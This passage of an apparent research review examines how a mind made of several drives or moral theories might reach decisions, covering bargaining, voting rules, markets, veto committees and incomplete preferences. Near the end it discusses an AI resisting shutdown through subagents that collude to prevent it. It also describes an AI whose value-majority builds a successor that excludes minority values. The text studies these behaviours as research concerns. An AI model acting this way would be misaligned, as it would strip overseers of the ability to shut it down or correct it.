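If a separate fair lottery settles each question, all four combinations are equally likely, and the expected score is 0 under both theories. One time in four, Jenny kills someone and helps homeless people, which scores −9 under both theories. If the delegates negotiate over both questions together, each side can give way on the question it cares less about. Jenny then lets the two die and funds the work on extinction, which scores 9 under both theories.

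This problem shrinks as the parliament makes more decisions at once. It would disappear if the delegates settled a whole life's choices in one session, but nobody could work out what they would agree to.

### Exaggeration, threats and permanent exclusion

*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* tries to turn the parliament into a formal model and raises the concern that delegates might bargain as hard as real politicians. A delegate who is nearly indifferent to a bill can demand more in return for supporting it by pretending to hate it. If all delegates do this, every opening position is extreme and nobody can tell who really cares. Delegates could also threaten to vote for something terrible unless the others make concessions. If a lottery weighted by votes decides the outcome, one vote in a hundred gives the terrible option a 1% chance, so even a small party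 could make a serious threat.

One participant proposed requiring delegates to reveal their true preferences, since the delegates are imaginary. This would stop them from exaggerating, but they could still make threats. Bostrom also wanted to rule out blackmail, though he admitted that he and Ord had not fully specified what to forbid.

The discussion also describes a problem from two workshops in Boston. Suppose an AI system chooses by a vote among several sets of values and is about to build a more powerful successor. A majority can vote for a successor that leaves out the minority's values, permanently ending the minority's influence. Plato's democratic soul has the same weakness, since a desire can use its turn in power to shut out the rest. None of the voting systems the workshop participants tried reliably stopped a majority from doing this. A special rule for building successors might,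 but they found it hard to define one without loopholes.

### Giving each theory its own resources

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, replace the parliament with a market. Each theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. Representatives can use their shares as their theories recommend or make deals with each other. In the ten-hour example, A would own seven hours and B would own three. B keeps its three hours even when utility is proportional to hours, unless A offers B something it prefers.

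Kaczmarek and colleagues contrast this with maximising expected choiceworthiness. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming children is worth five times as much as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. Under the weighted sum, her whole fortune goes to deworming, while in the market 40% goes to soup kitchens.

Dividing the money can also be wasteful. In another case, Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that holds it is wrong to create anyone. Acting alone, one representative would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Nets that protect children from malaria have some value under both theories. In the example, the divided spending is worth 0 to each theory and spending everything on nets is worth 3, so the representatives agree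 on nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues choose among possible deals by Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal.

They use the version of Nash bargaining that gives every representative equal power over those gains. This again creates a reason to split theories, because a theory with two representatives could get a larger share of the gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version weights each theory's gain by its credence, so splitting makes no difference.

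Some choices offer nothing to divide between theories, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing two people. Suppose someone has a credence of 10% in a theory that favours pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each representative a lottery ticket, so that the person pushes the man with a probability of 10%. One of them finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to take whichever action the lottery would most probably select, which leaves the minority theory with nothing in such cases, as Bostrom and Ord's hidden plurality vote does.

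Jenny's two decisions are a problem for the market too, because the result depends on whether her representatives bargain over them together. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that people treat everything they can decide at one time as a single decision. Jenny can easily make both decisions at once, so she would reach the outcome that scores 9 for both theories.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a different doubt about using Nash bargaining to justify splitting donations. If each theory's score rises in proportion to the money it receives, Nash bargaining ranks a fixed split equally with a lottery for the whole sum in which each theory's chance of winning equals its share of the split. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole sum. The lottery would also be unsuitable for a drive like thirst, which must be satisfied every day.

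### Two voting rules in trolley experiments

Ecoffet and Lehman built software agents that choose between moral theories by voting, and tested them in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In the simplest grid, a runaway trolley heads towards a group of 1 to 10 people. The agent can use a switch to divert the trolley onto a track where it will hit one person. The utilitarian theory loses a point for each person harmed. The deontological theory loses a point only for harm the agent causes, so it favours doing nothing.

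Under the first rule, Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network, which learns to vote to best serve that theory. Each network has a fixed budget of votes for the whole episode and, at every step, casts some of them for or against the available actions. The program multiplies each network's votes by its theory's credence, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

Variance voting leaves no room for tactics. The program estimates how valuable each action would be to each theory in the long run, given how the whole agent will behave later. It then applies variance normalisation and adds the results:

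score of an action = sum over theories of credence × (value − average value) / standard deviation

The average is over the actions available at that moment, while the standard deviation reflects all the situations the agent encounters. A theory's vote therefore counts for more when its stakes are higher than usual.

With a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won under Nash voting, however many people were in danger. Neither network had a later decision to save votes for, so both used all their votes at once. When an episode had two trolley problems but only one vote budget, the agent saved votes if the stakes in the first problem were low.

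A budget of this kind could help drive B if the two drives voted on each of the ten hours separately. Suppose each drive has ten votes for the day, and A puts one on every hour, where it counts as 0.7. B can win four hours by putting 2.5 votes on each, which count as 0.75 per hour. A could respond by concentrating its votes too, but it cannot beat B in every hour unless it guesses where B will put its votes.

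Under variance voting, the agent became more willing to divert the trolley as the number of people in danger, X, rose. For example, if an agent faces only this choice and X is spread evenly from 1 to 10, then under the formula it diverts the trolley away from two people if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 84%, and away from ten people if its credence is above 37%.

Another grid included a compromise. The agent could push a large man onto the track, the best option for utilitarianism and the worst for deontology. It could also do nothing, the best option for deontology, or divert the trolley towards two people, a middling result for both. Nash voting almost never produced the compromise, because even a slight lead in credence let one theory's best option win. Variance voting produced it whenever the credences were fairly close. Nash voting also produced it occasionally after Ecoffet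 and Lehman trained the networks without identifying the opposing theory to them, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the problem.

Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the simple grid. Utilitarianism scored it at −300 and deontology at −10, so it was never the best choice under either theory. But it greatly increased the spread of the utilitarian scores, which shrank the normalized difference between diverting the trolley and doing nothing. In many cases the agent stopped diverting the trolley. In the one-choice calculation above, the credence in utilitarianism needed for the agent to save ten people rises from 37% to about 78%. Anyone able to add terrible options could therefore weaken a theory's influence without changing its credence. The doomsday action had no effect on Nash voting.

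Variance voting never picks an action that every theory considers worse than another, but irrelevant options can change its result. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Arrow's theorem means that a voting rule of this kind will have some such flaw.

The experiments are only a first test. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version once, and Nash voting often failed to settle on a stable result. In those cases they picked the plot they thought most representative. When they gave Nash voting two problems in a row with the compromise option, it never settled. Variance voting was steadier, but they constructed an example in which it would switch back and forth forever. They also warned, without testing it, that under Nash voting a network might learn to steer the agent into situations where a rival theory has a great deal at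 stake, so that the rival uses up its votes.

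## Bargaining between a large drive and a small one

Two of the proposals for moral uncertainty used Nash bargaining. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant applies the same rule to the ordinary motives of one person. He builds on it a wider account of rational choice called geometric rationality, after the geometric mean, an average that multiplies numbers instead of adding them.

In his example, two thirds of a person wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. The world-saving part first argues that it should get all the time because two thirds is more than one third. That arrangement doesn't last, and after the two parts bargain, the person spends two thirds of the time on saving the world and one third on games.

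### The weighted product

Nash bargaining picks the deal that maximises the product of the subagents' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each subagent gets without a deal. If the subagents have different weights, the rule first raises each gain to the power of that subagent's weight.

In the ten-hour example, suppose that neither drive gets any time without an agreement. If A gets *h* hours, the product is

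*h*^0.7 × (10 − *h*)^0.3

The logarithm of this product peaks at the same value of *h* and is easier to work with. Setting its slope to zero gives

0.7/*h* − 0.3/(10 − *h*) = 0

so 7 − 0.7*h* = 0.3*h*, and *h* = 7. Seven hours for A and three for B score 5.43, compared with 5 for an even split, 4.66 for nine hours to one, and 0 for giving A the whole day.

The weighted sum gave A everything because an hour is worth the same to a drive no matter how many hours it already has. The product depends on percentage changes. When A has seven hours and B has three, moving one minute from B to A increases A's time by 1/420 and reduces B's by 1/180. Multiplied by the weights of 0.7 and 0.3, both changes come to 1/600, so there is no reason to move the minute.

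If any drive gains nothing, the product is zero, so the rule never leaves a drive with nothing when some deal would benefit every drive. A drive's share can still be very small. With a weight of 0.01, it would get six minutes of the ten hours.

### Nash's axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived the rule for two equally skilled bargainers from a few conditions on a fair bargain. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives four:

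- Pareto optimality: no other available agreement is better for one bargainer without being worse for another.
- Symmetry: if the bargainers are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero of a bargainer's utility scale does not change the agreement.
- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the agreed one remains, the agreement stands.

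Only the product with equal weights meets all four conditions. The proof starts by rescaling the two utilities so that disagreement gives each bargainer 0 and the option with the highest product gives each of them 1. No option can then give the two a total above 2, because a lottery between the highest-product option and a small enough chance of that option would have a product above 1. The real options therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which no total exceeds 2. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, the agreement in that larger set must give each bargainer 1. The real set also contains this option, so by contraction independence it is the agreement there too. Unequal weights such as 0.7 and 0.3 break symmetry but keep the other three conditions.

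Because of scale invariance, nobody has to compare one drive's units with another's. If B counts each hour as 10 instead of 1, the product for every division rises by the same factor, 10^0.3 or about 2, so seven hours to three is still the best division. Under the weighted sum, the same change gave B the whole day. Garrabrant multiplies the world-saving part's utility by an astronomically large number, and the result does not change.

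If the units are comparable, maximizing the product of the gains can lower their total. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter their belongings, and the deal with the largest product gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. In that deal, Bill hands over a ball that is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. If he kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall from 60 to 56.

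Contraction independence is the most controversial of the four conditions. Suppose A and B have equal weights and agree to split ten hours evenly, and then B loses the ability to use more than five. Nash's rule keeps the agreement, even though B now gets the most it could and A gets only half. Someone might object that B should be in a weaker position because it has lost its best options. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, an alternative that Kıbrıs describes, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. A would get 6.7 of a possible ten hours and B 3.3 of a possible five, so Nash's rule protects B better in this case.

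The product gives less to a drive that needs its first hour much more than its third, because a small amount nearly satisfies that drive and it loses little when its share shrinks. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. If both sides' utilities are proportional to what they get, they settle on one half. If the candidate's utility is instead the square root of the tariff, they settle on one third. If B's utility were the square root of its hours and A's stayed proportional, B would get only about 1.8 hours instead of three.

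### Saving the world in five possible worlds

After the two parts agree on a split, Garrabrant's world-saving part proposes that the person first find out how much influence they have over the world's fate, then work if it is high and play if it is low. Garrabrant models this with five possible worlds, numbered 1 to 5. An hour of work does twice as much good in world 2 as in world 1, and five times as much in world 5. The parts bargain before they know which world they are in.

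The product is highest when the person spends all their time playing in worlds 1 and 2 and all their time working in worlds 3, 4 and 5. Both parts do better than if the person worked two thirds of the time in every world. Across the five worlds, the good done rises from 10 units to 12, and the time for games rises from 1.67 worlds' worth to 2.

Garrabrant nevertheless thinks this treats the games part unfairly. The wish to save the world may apply equally to every possible world, but the wish to play games is about the world the person is actually in. Someone who turns out to live in world 5 never plays, and the games they would have played in world 1 don't make up for that. He therefore replaces the single games drive with five, one for each world, and divides its weight of one third equally among them. The table shows the share of time spent on games under each model.

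| World | Good done per hour of work | Games, with one games drive | Games, with five games drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 4 | 0% | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 20% |

With five games drives, the good done falls back to 10 units, and the time for games rises to 2.28 worlds' worth. The world-saving part gets no time in world 1 but doesn't object, because it prefers to have the time in world 5.

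The games drives have a combined weight of one third in both models. The models differ in whether gains in one world can make up for losses in another. For thirst they cannot, but an agent that bargained for a single thirst drive across all its possible futures might agree to go without water in some of them. Whoever sets up the bargaining has to decide which drives to divide into a separate drive for each future, because Nash's axioms do not determine this.

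### Disagreement points and threats

The product avoids comparing units, but it makes the result depend on what each drive gets if they fail to agree (its disagreement value). When utility is proportional to hours, each drive gets its disagreement value plus a share of the remaining hours proportional to its weight. The table gives results for the ten-hour example, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Without an agreement | A's hours | B's hours |
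|---|---|---|
| Neither drive gets anything | 7 | 3 |
| A gets five hours, B gets nothing | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| B gets two hours, A gets nothing | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| A gets nothing, B suffers harm as bad as losing two hours | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| A gets nothing, B suffers harm as bad as losing five hours | 10 | 0 |
| B gets nothing, A suffers harm as bad as losing five hours | 5.5 | 4.5 |

A drive therefore gains just from being able to harm another. In the fifth row, B gives up the entire day to avoid something worse. Any harm that B counts as worse than losing about 4.3 hours would have the same effect. A small drive can make threats too, as in the last row. Minsky's Wrecker can make this kind of threat, since it can hold out until both it and Builder lose control.

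Nash's 1950 theory excludes such cases by assuming that neither side can affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations with threats. *Bargaining*, a set of university lecture notes, defines the disagreement point as what each player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Threats still affect the bargain under this definition, because B can guarantee itself less if A can harm it.

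A bargainer can also gain by bluffing. Critch (2017) notes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a bargainer may exaggerate how well it would do without a deal in order to get better terms.

An engineer building an agent can avoid these problems by fixing the disagreement point in advance, so nothing the drives do or claim can move it. The engineer can also set it to protect a weak drive. If B's disagreement value is two hours, B gets at least two hours whatever its weight, and with a weight of 0.01 it would get 2.08 hours. A person has less control, because their disagreement point depends on what their drives would really do, such as keep them awake all night.

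### Preferring a lottery to both of its outcomes

Suppose the agent cannot divide the day, so one drive must get all ten hours. Giving the day to either drive scores 0, because the other gains nothing. If a lottery gives A the day with a probability of 0.7, A expects seven hours and B expects three, so the lottery scores 5.43. Nash allowed for this, writing that a fair bargain might let chance decide who gains.

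An agent that obeys expected utility theory never strictly prefers a lottery to both of its outcomes, since a lottery's value is an average of theirs. Preferring the coin toss to a certain day for either drive breaks the independence axiom. The agent here is indifferent between a day for A and a day for B, so by the axiom it should stay indifferent when a 50% chance of a day for B is mixed into each. But the first option then becomes a fair coin toss, which scores 5, while the second is still a certain day for B, which scores 0, so the agent prefers the first.

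Garrabrant accepts this and rejects the axiom. In his example, a married couple is choosing where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston. There is an 80% chance that the husband will get a job offer in California. He would like California far more than either city, and the wife likes it about as much as Boston. Garrabrant gives no figures for these preferences, so suppose that California is worth 2 to the wife and 20 to the husband, that the two have equal weights, and that the other values are as follows.

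| | Wife | Husband | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Boston | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 16.8 | 37.0 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 17.8 | 35.6 |

The couple would choose Boston if they had no chance of moving to California, but because they do, they plan to move to Atlanta if the offer falls through. The husband already does well from the plan as a whole, so it is fair for the wife to get what she prefers in the remaining cases.

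A common argument for independence is that people who violate it will pay money for no gain. Suppose the offer falls through, leaving only Atlanta and Boston. Boston has the higher product, so the couple might pay a penny to switch their plan from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because the husband agreed to Atlanta in exchange for a good chance of California, and the couple stand by that bargain. This protects them from the loss, but it means they act on a possibility they know is gone. Another couple with the same tastes and the same two cities to choose from would move to Boston if they had never had a chance of California.

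One objection is that the couple could do better by moving to Boston and having the husband compensate the wife. Garrabrant agrees that if they could transfer value freely at a fixed rate, they should maximise their total value and use transfers to compensate her. He assumes that they can't, since little could make up for living in the wrong city. Drives inside one person may have even fewer ways to compensate each other.

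A more serious objection is that the couple could behave this way without giving up independence. Critch shows that if an agent can choose at random between policies (complete plans for what to do in each situation), then every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. Here, one point for the wife has to count as about 7.6 points for the husband. California then scores 35, Atlanta 27 and Boston 24, so the couple take California if they can and Atlanta otherwise. A couple who adopted those weights from the start would make the same choices, satisfy independence and never need to think about the lost offer.

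On this view, Nash bargaining is a procedure for setting up an ordinary utility maximiser, and the disagreement is about the weights. If California had never been possible, the couple would have maximised the product by counting one point for the wife as 4.5 for the husband, which favours Boston. Garrabrant treats this sensitivity to lost possibilities as part of what the couple prefer, because they care about fairness across everything that might have happened. His critics reply that a rule for reaching fair compromises is useful but is not a preference.

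The weighted sum is also a poor substitute in the ten-hour example, because it can never single out a split of seven hours to three. Critch describes this as a general problem with using a weighted sum to reach a particular compromise, and suggests changing the utilities very slightly to break ties.

### Weights that follow predictions

So far the drives have agreed about how likely each event is. Critch's main result is about an agent that serves parties with different beliefs, like the robot dividing Alice and Bob's cake. He proved that, to be Pareto optimal, the agent must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the agent has since observed. If the parties share beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

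Suppose that A starts with a weight of 0.7 and B with 0.3, and that something happens to which A had given a probability of 0.5 and B only 0.1. The new weights are in proportion to

A: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

B: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

Dividing each by their total of 0.38 gives A a weight of about 92% and B a weight of about 8%. If the event had not happened, B would have had 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 against A's 0.35, and B's weight would have risen to about 44%.

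Both drives would accept this arrangement in advance because the shifting weights work like a bet that each side expects to win. B thinks there is a 90% chance that its weight will rise to 44%, so it expects an average weight of 40%. A expects an average of 74%.

The proof treats the two parties' outlooks as rival theories about a single world, with a hidden coin deciding which is true. The coin lands on A's side with a probability of 0.7, in which case A's beliefs are correct and A's utility is the one to maximise. Otherwise, B's beliefs and utility are the correct ones. The best policy for this imaginary problem is also Pareto optimal for the real parties, and an agent following it would update its estimate of how the coin landed with each observation. Critch suggests that a person made up of several such outlooks might experience the shift in weights as finding the answer to a moral question.

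Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tried the method on a small grid representing a frozen lake. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work as intended. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed one move in five would slip. In the first run, no moves slipped. The agent set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned towards goal 1. Under the second party's beliefs, eight successes in a row had a probability of only 17%, so the first party's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's.

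In the second run, moves could slip, and the first one did. The first party had given a slip zero probability, so its weight fell to zero. Later updates only multiply that weight by new probabilities, so it stays at zero. A drive therefore loses all its influence permanently if it is wrong even once about something it was completely certain of.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing party expected as each run went on. In the first run, the second party remained optimistic until the agent turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. The researchers worried that a party in this position might want to end the cooperation rather than honour a bet that had been attractive beforehand.

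A drive can also lose its influence gradually. If A gives a probability of 0.5 to what happens each day and B gives 0.4, B's weight falls from 30% to about half a percent in twenty days, unless B learns to predict better. This happens regardless of how much B's goal matters, so a hunger drive may lose influence because it forecasts the weather badly, even though hunger is no less important to the body.

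Critch acknowledges that Pareto optimality is not enough for a fair agreement, since a policy that serves one party and ignores the other can also be Pareto optimal. His theorem does not account for disagreement points or specify the starting weights. It also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and has already learned what it can from them. An engineer could set a minimum for B's weight. But if the minimum ever changed what the agent did, there would generally be another policy that both drives would have preferred at the start, because each expected to win the bet.

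## A committee in which every part has a veto

Nash bargaining starts from what each drive gets if there is no deal. A simpler rule uses the agent's present situation as that fallback each time the agent considers a change. The agent accepts the change if at least one subagent gains and none loses, and otherwise stays as it is, so every subagent has a veto.

John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, described an agent that prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms to a plain cheese pizza, and likes a pizza with both best. It won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms, or mushrooms for pepperoni. Wentworth modelled the agent as a committee of two, in which one member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Neither member vetoes adding a topping, but one of them always vetoes a swap.

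The agent's preferences are incomplete, which violates the first of Harsanyi's axioms. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Giving up completeness also makes the committee compatible with Arrow's theorem, because the veto rule meets four of Arrow's conditions and fails only the one that requires a full ranking.

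A gap in an agent's preferences is different from a tie. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, tells them apart by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take the first if it gains an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Forced choices can hide such gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that people who provide the preference data used to align AI systems generally have to pick one of two options and can't answer that they are unable to compare the two.

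The gap in the pizza example comes from the veto, since having several drives does not by itself create gaps. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that a shopper who cares about both apples and oranges may still rank every possible basket. The weighted sum also ranks every option.

### How many members a committee needs

A ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked but never goes in a circle is a partial order. It can be represented as a committee in which each member scores every option, and X is at least as good as Y exactly when no member scores X lower than Y. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension. Wentworth states that a finite set of options needs only finitely many members, while an infinite set may need infinitely many.

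| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The order dimension here is two, because a single member would either prefer one topping or score both equally, which would make a tie rather than a gap.

Now add olives. Suppose an extra topping always improves a pizza, but the agent can't rank two pizzas if each has a topping that the other lacks. Then it needs three members:

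- It can't rank pepperoni alone against mushroom with olives, so some member must prefer pepperoni alone. That member must also prefer pepperoni alone to mushroom alone, since taking off the olives can't help.
- By the same reasoning, some member must prefer mushroom alone to pepperoni with olives, and therefore to pepperoni alone. This can't be the same member.
- A third member must prefer olives alone to pepperoni with mushroom, and the same argument rules out the first two.

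More options don't always require more members. In the ten-hour example, the committee can't rank any two of the eleven ways to divide the day into whole hours. Two members are enough to produce this result, because A and B rank the divisions in opposite orders.

Wentworth applies the model to markets. Even at the same prices, a market's holdings depend on which traders have grown rich, and the traders never agree to redistribute their wealth. He also suggests that people behave approximately like such a committee. However, *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports an experiment on choice under uncertainty in which people's preferences had gaps and also violated transitivity. A veto committee can produce the gaps but not the violations.

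### What the veto protects

Suppose drive A has seven of the ten hours and drive B has three. Any other division takes time from one of them, and that drive vetoes it. B's three hours are safe however small its weight, because the rule doesn't use weights. The rule doesn't compare the drives' scales either, so counting each of B's hours as 10 instead of 1 changes nothing. A logarithmic pool, which multiplies probability distributions together, gives its members something close to this veto.

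But if A starts with all ten hours, A vetoes every transfer and B never gets any time. This is because a veto only lets a part keep what it already has, which may be less than a fair share.

The veto also gives B no claim to anything new. Suppose the seven-to-three day gains two free hours. A proposal to give both to A passes because B loses nothing, and B can't win them back later. A proposal to give both to B would have passed if it had come first, so the order of proposals matters a great deal. Nash bargaining, with the existing seven and three hours as the disagreement point, would give 1.4 of the new hours to A and 0.6 to B.

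The rule also favours the current behaviour, even when continuing it is dangerous, because only changes need approval. If an animal is eating while its thirst grows, thirst can't veto further eating, but hunger can veto a break to drink, even when its objection is trivial and the need for water is urgent.

### Can anyone exploit the committee?

A common defence of complete preferences is that an agent without them could lose out through its own choices. Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a money-pump argument is meant to show that agents with a certain kind of preference can be led to pay for something that was already theirs, even when they know all the decisions ahead. In the classic example, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays for each swap until it is back where it started.

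Thornley describes a version of the money pump for incomplete preferences, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested. An agent that has the egg can swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It has no preference against either swap, so it might make both and end up a dollar poorer.

The veto committee avoids this because at least one member prefers the egg to the album and blocks the first swap. In general, members accept a change only if it makes none of them worse off, so a series of accepted changes can't leave any member worse off.

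But the committee can miss gains. Suppose the second swap offers the egg *plus* a dollar. The committee still refuses to give up the egg for the album, so it never gets the dollar, although every member would have been at least as well off with it.

### Trading the veto away

Missed gains like this led Wentworth to change his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that committee members can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. They credit the idea to Nate Soares, another AI researcher. In their example, David and John share a pizza. The table gives each person's utility for each topping.

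| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto.

Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and will get one offer. If they have mushroom, they can trade it for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, they can trade it for pepperoni. With vetoes, one of them blocks either trade, so they keep what they have, which is worth 2 to David and 1.5 to John on average. With the contract, they make the trade and are equally likely to end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which raises the average to 2.5 for David and 2 for John.

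The contract fails if one kind of offer is much more common. If they start with anchovy 80% of the time, David's average falls from 2.6 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by holding a lottery at signing to decide whether David's veto will lapse. In this example, the chance that it will is one in four. The chance of ending up with anchovy is then still 80%, and the other 20% changes from mushroom to pepperoni. Both averages rise by 0.2.

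This kind of gain is possible whenever the committee prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such preferences are unstable, because the members have a reason to keep signing contracts until no such trio of options is left. One utility function then describes the committee's choices, and any two options that remain unranked can have the same score. The four pizzas in Wentworth's original example contain no such trio, but adding olives creates several.

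The contract protects a minority drive on average rather than in each decision. B can refuse to sign a contract that lowers its expected utility, but once it signs, it has no veto and can lose on a particular day. How much B gains depends on how well it bargains. In the ten-hour example, B gains nothing from a contract, because any increase in its expected hours would reduce A's.

The argument needs several conditions, and Wentworth and Lorell call it a sketch, not a rigorous proof. The members must be able to bind themselves, or David could bring back his veto as soon as anchovy arrived. They must also agree on how likely each offer is. If they disagree, there may be no set of probabilities that suits both, although bets between them might help. The simple version assumes that members think ahead when they sign but not when they trade. That would make sense if a designer or evolution set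 the preferences beforehand, in which case even drives that can't negotiate, such as thirst, could lose their vetoes. And if an option's value changes as new information arrives, the contract has to be a plan for different circumstances rather than a fixed ranking.

Wentworth and Lorell also challenge economists, most of whom think that no single utility function describes most real markets. They argue that if this is true, people should be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts.

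### Gambles between options that no one can rank

The randomised contract has a further problem if the committee is really one agent with gaps in its preferences. The contract improves the overall chances, but in any particular case it may turn a mushroom pizza into an anchovy one, or an anchovy pizza into a pepperoni one, and in neither case does the agent prefer the new pizza to the old one.

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue that a rational agent must prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of outcomes the agent prefers. The rival view permits an agent to turn down such a gamble if the option it chooses instead is guaranteed not to lead to an outcome it likes less. Francis and Gustafsson's argument supports the contract, since swapping a 20% chance of mushroom for a 20% chance of pepperoni is an improvement of this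 kind.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, raises a different problem. It seems plausible that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. A committee that votes on expected utility violates this principle. For example, two drives might choose between tossing a coin for all ten hours and taking four hours each for certain, with two wasted. Each drive expects five hours from the toss, so the committee prefers it. But the committee doesn't prefer either result of the toss to the certain division, because either result leaves one drive with nothing. Lederman proves that, with enough variety in the options, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both this principle and independence, and takes this as a reason to explore theories that give up independence.

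### Planning ahead instead

Thornley's answer to the money pump is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg for the album then refuses the egg minus a dollar. The policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which trades are coming and plans for them. Such an agent goes on to the second choice only if some option there is no worse than what it turned down. Because its preferences are transitive, anything it prefers to that option is also no worse than what it turned down.

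He also disputes the broader claim that agents must either maximise expected utility or follow a strategy that some other strategy beats. He argues that the theorems people cite for this claim don't state it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes completeness and so can't show that agents need it. A critic replied in the comments with a short proof that an agent immune to money pumps can't have circular preferences. Thornley accepted it as a theorem, but the proof begins with an agent that can put a price on every swap, which already assumes completeness.

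*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) extended the defence to missed gains. Petersen's agent compares whole plans, discards any that is worse than another, and picks freely among the rest. If it knows the album will lead to the egg plus a dollar, it discards the plan of keeping the plain egg. Petersen proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. So it can get the gains the contract was meant to provide while keeping gaps in its preferences.

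These policies preserve incomplete preferences but not the veto. An agent that picks freely between options it can't rank might move from giving A seven hours and B three to giving A ten and B none.

Wentworth objected that once Petersen's agent has picked a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's article had already addressed a similar worry with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. Petersen also proved that unexpected new options can narrow such choices only so far. If the agent can rank options within each group but not across groups, it always remains free to choose between the best of each group.

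The dispute matters in practice because Thornley proposed using gaps in preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. A system with no preference between an early shutdown and a later one would have no reason to spend resources changing the timing. Wentworth worries that the system's parts might strike a deal to sometimes arrange its shutdown and sometimes prevent it. Petersen answered that a single agent with gaps need not behave like a group of traders, but conceded that for an agent built from subagents, collusion "seems like the major initial hurdle". Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to that problem greatly reduce performance.

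## Parts modelled as probability distributions

In most of the proposals so far, the parts are agents, but what they produce together is not an agent. It is an outcome such as a vote, a contract or a division of hours. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues that AI safety needs a mathematical theory in which the parts and the whole are the same kind of object. One theory could then describe a person's drives, the person, and the company that employs the person, including conflicts between those levels. Richard Ngo has a similar aim. He first sketched how such an agent might work, and later helped to prove theorems about a simple version in which every part is a probability distribution.

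### Goals that bargain with each other

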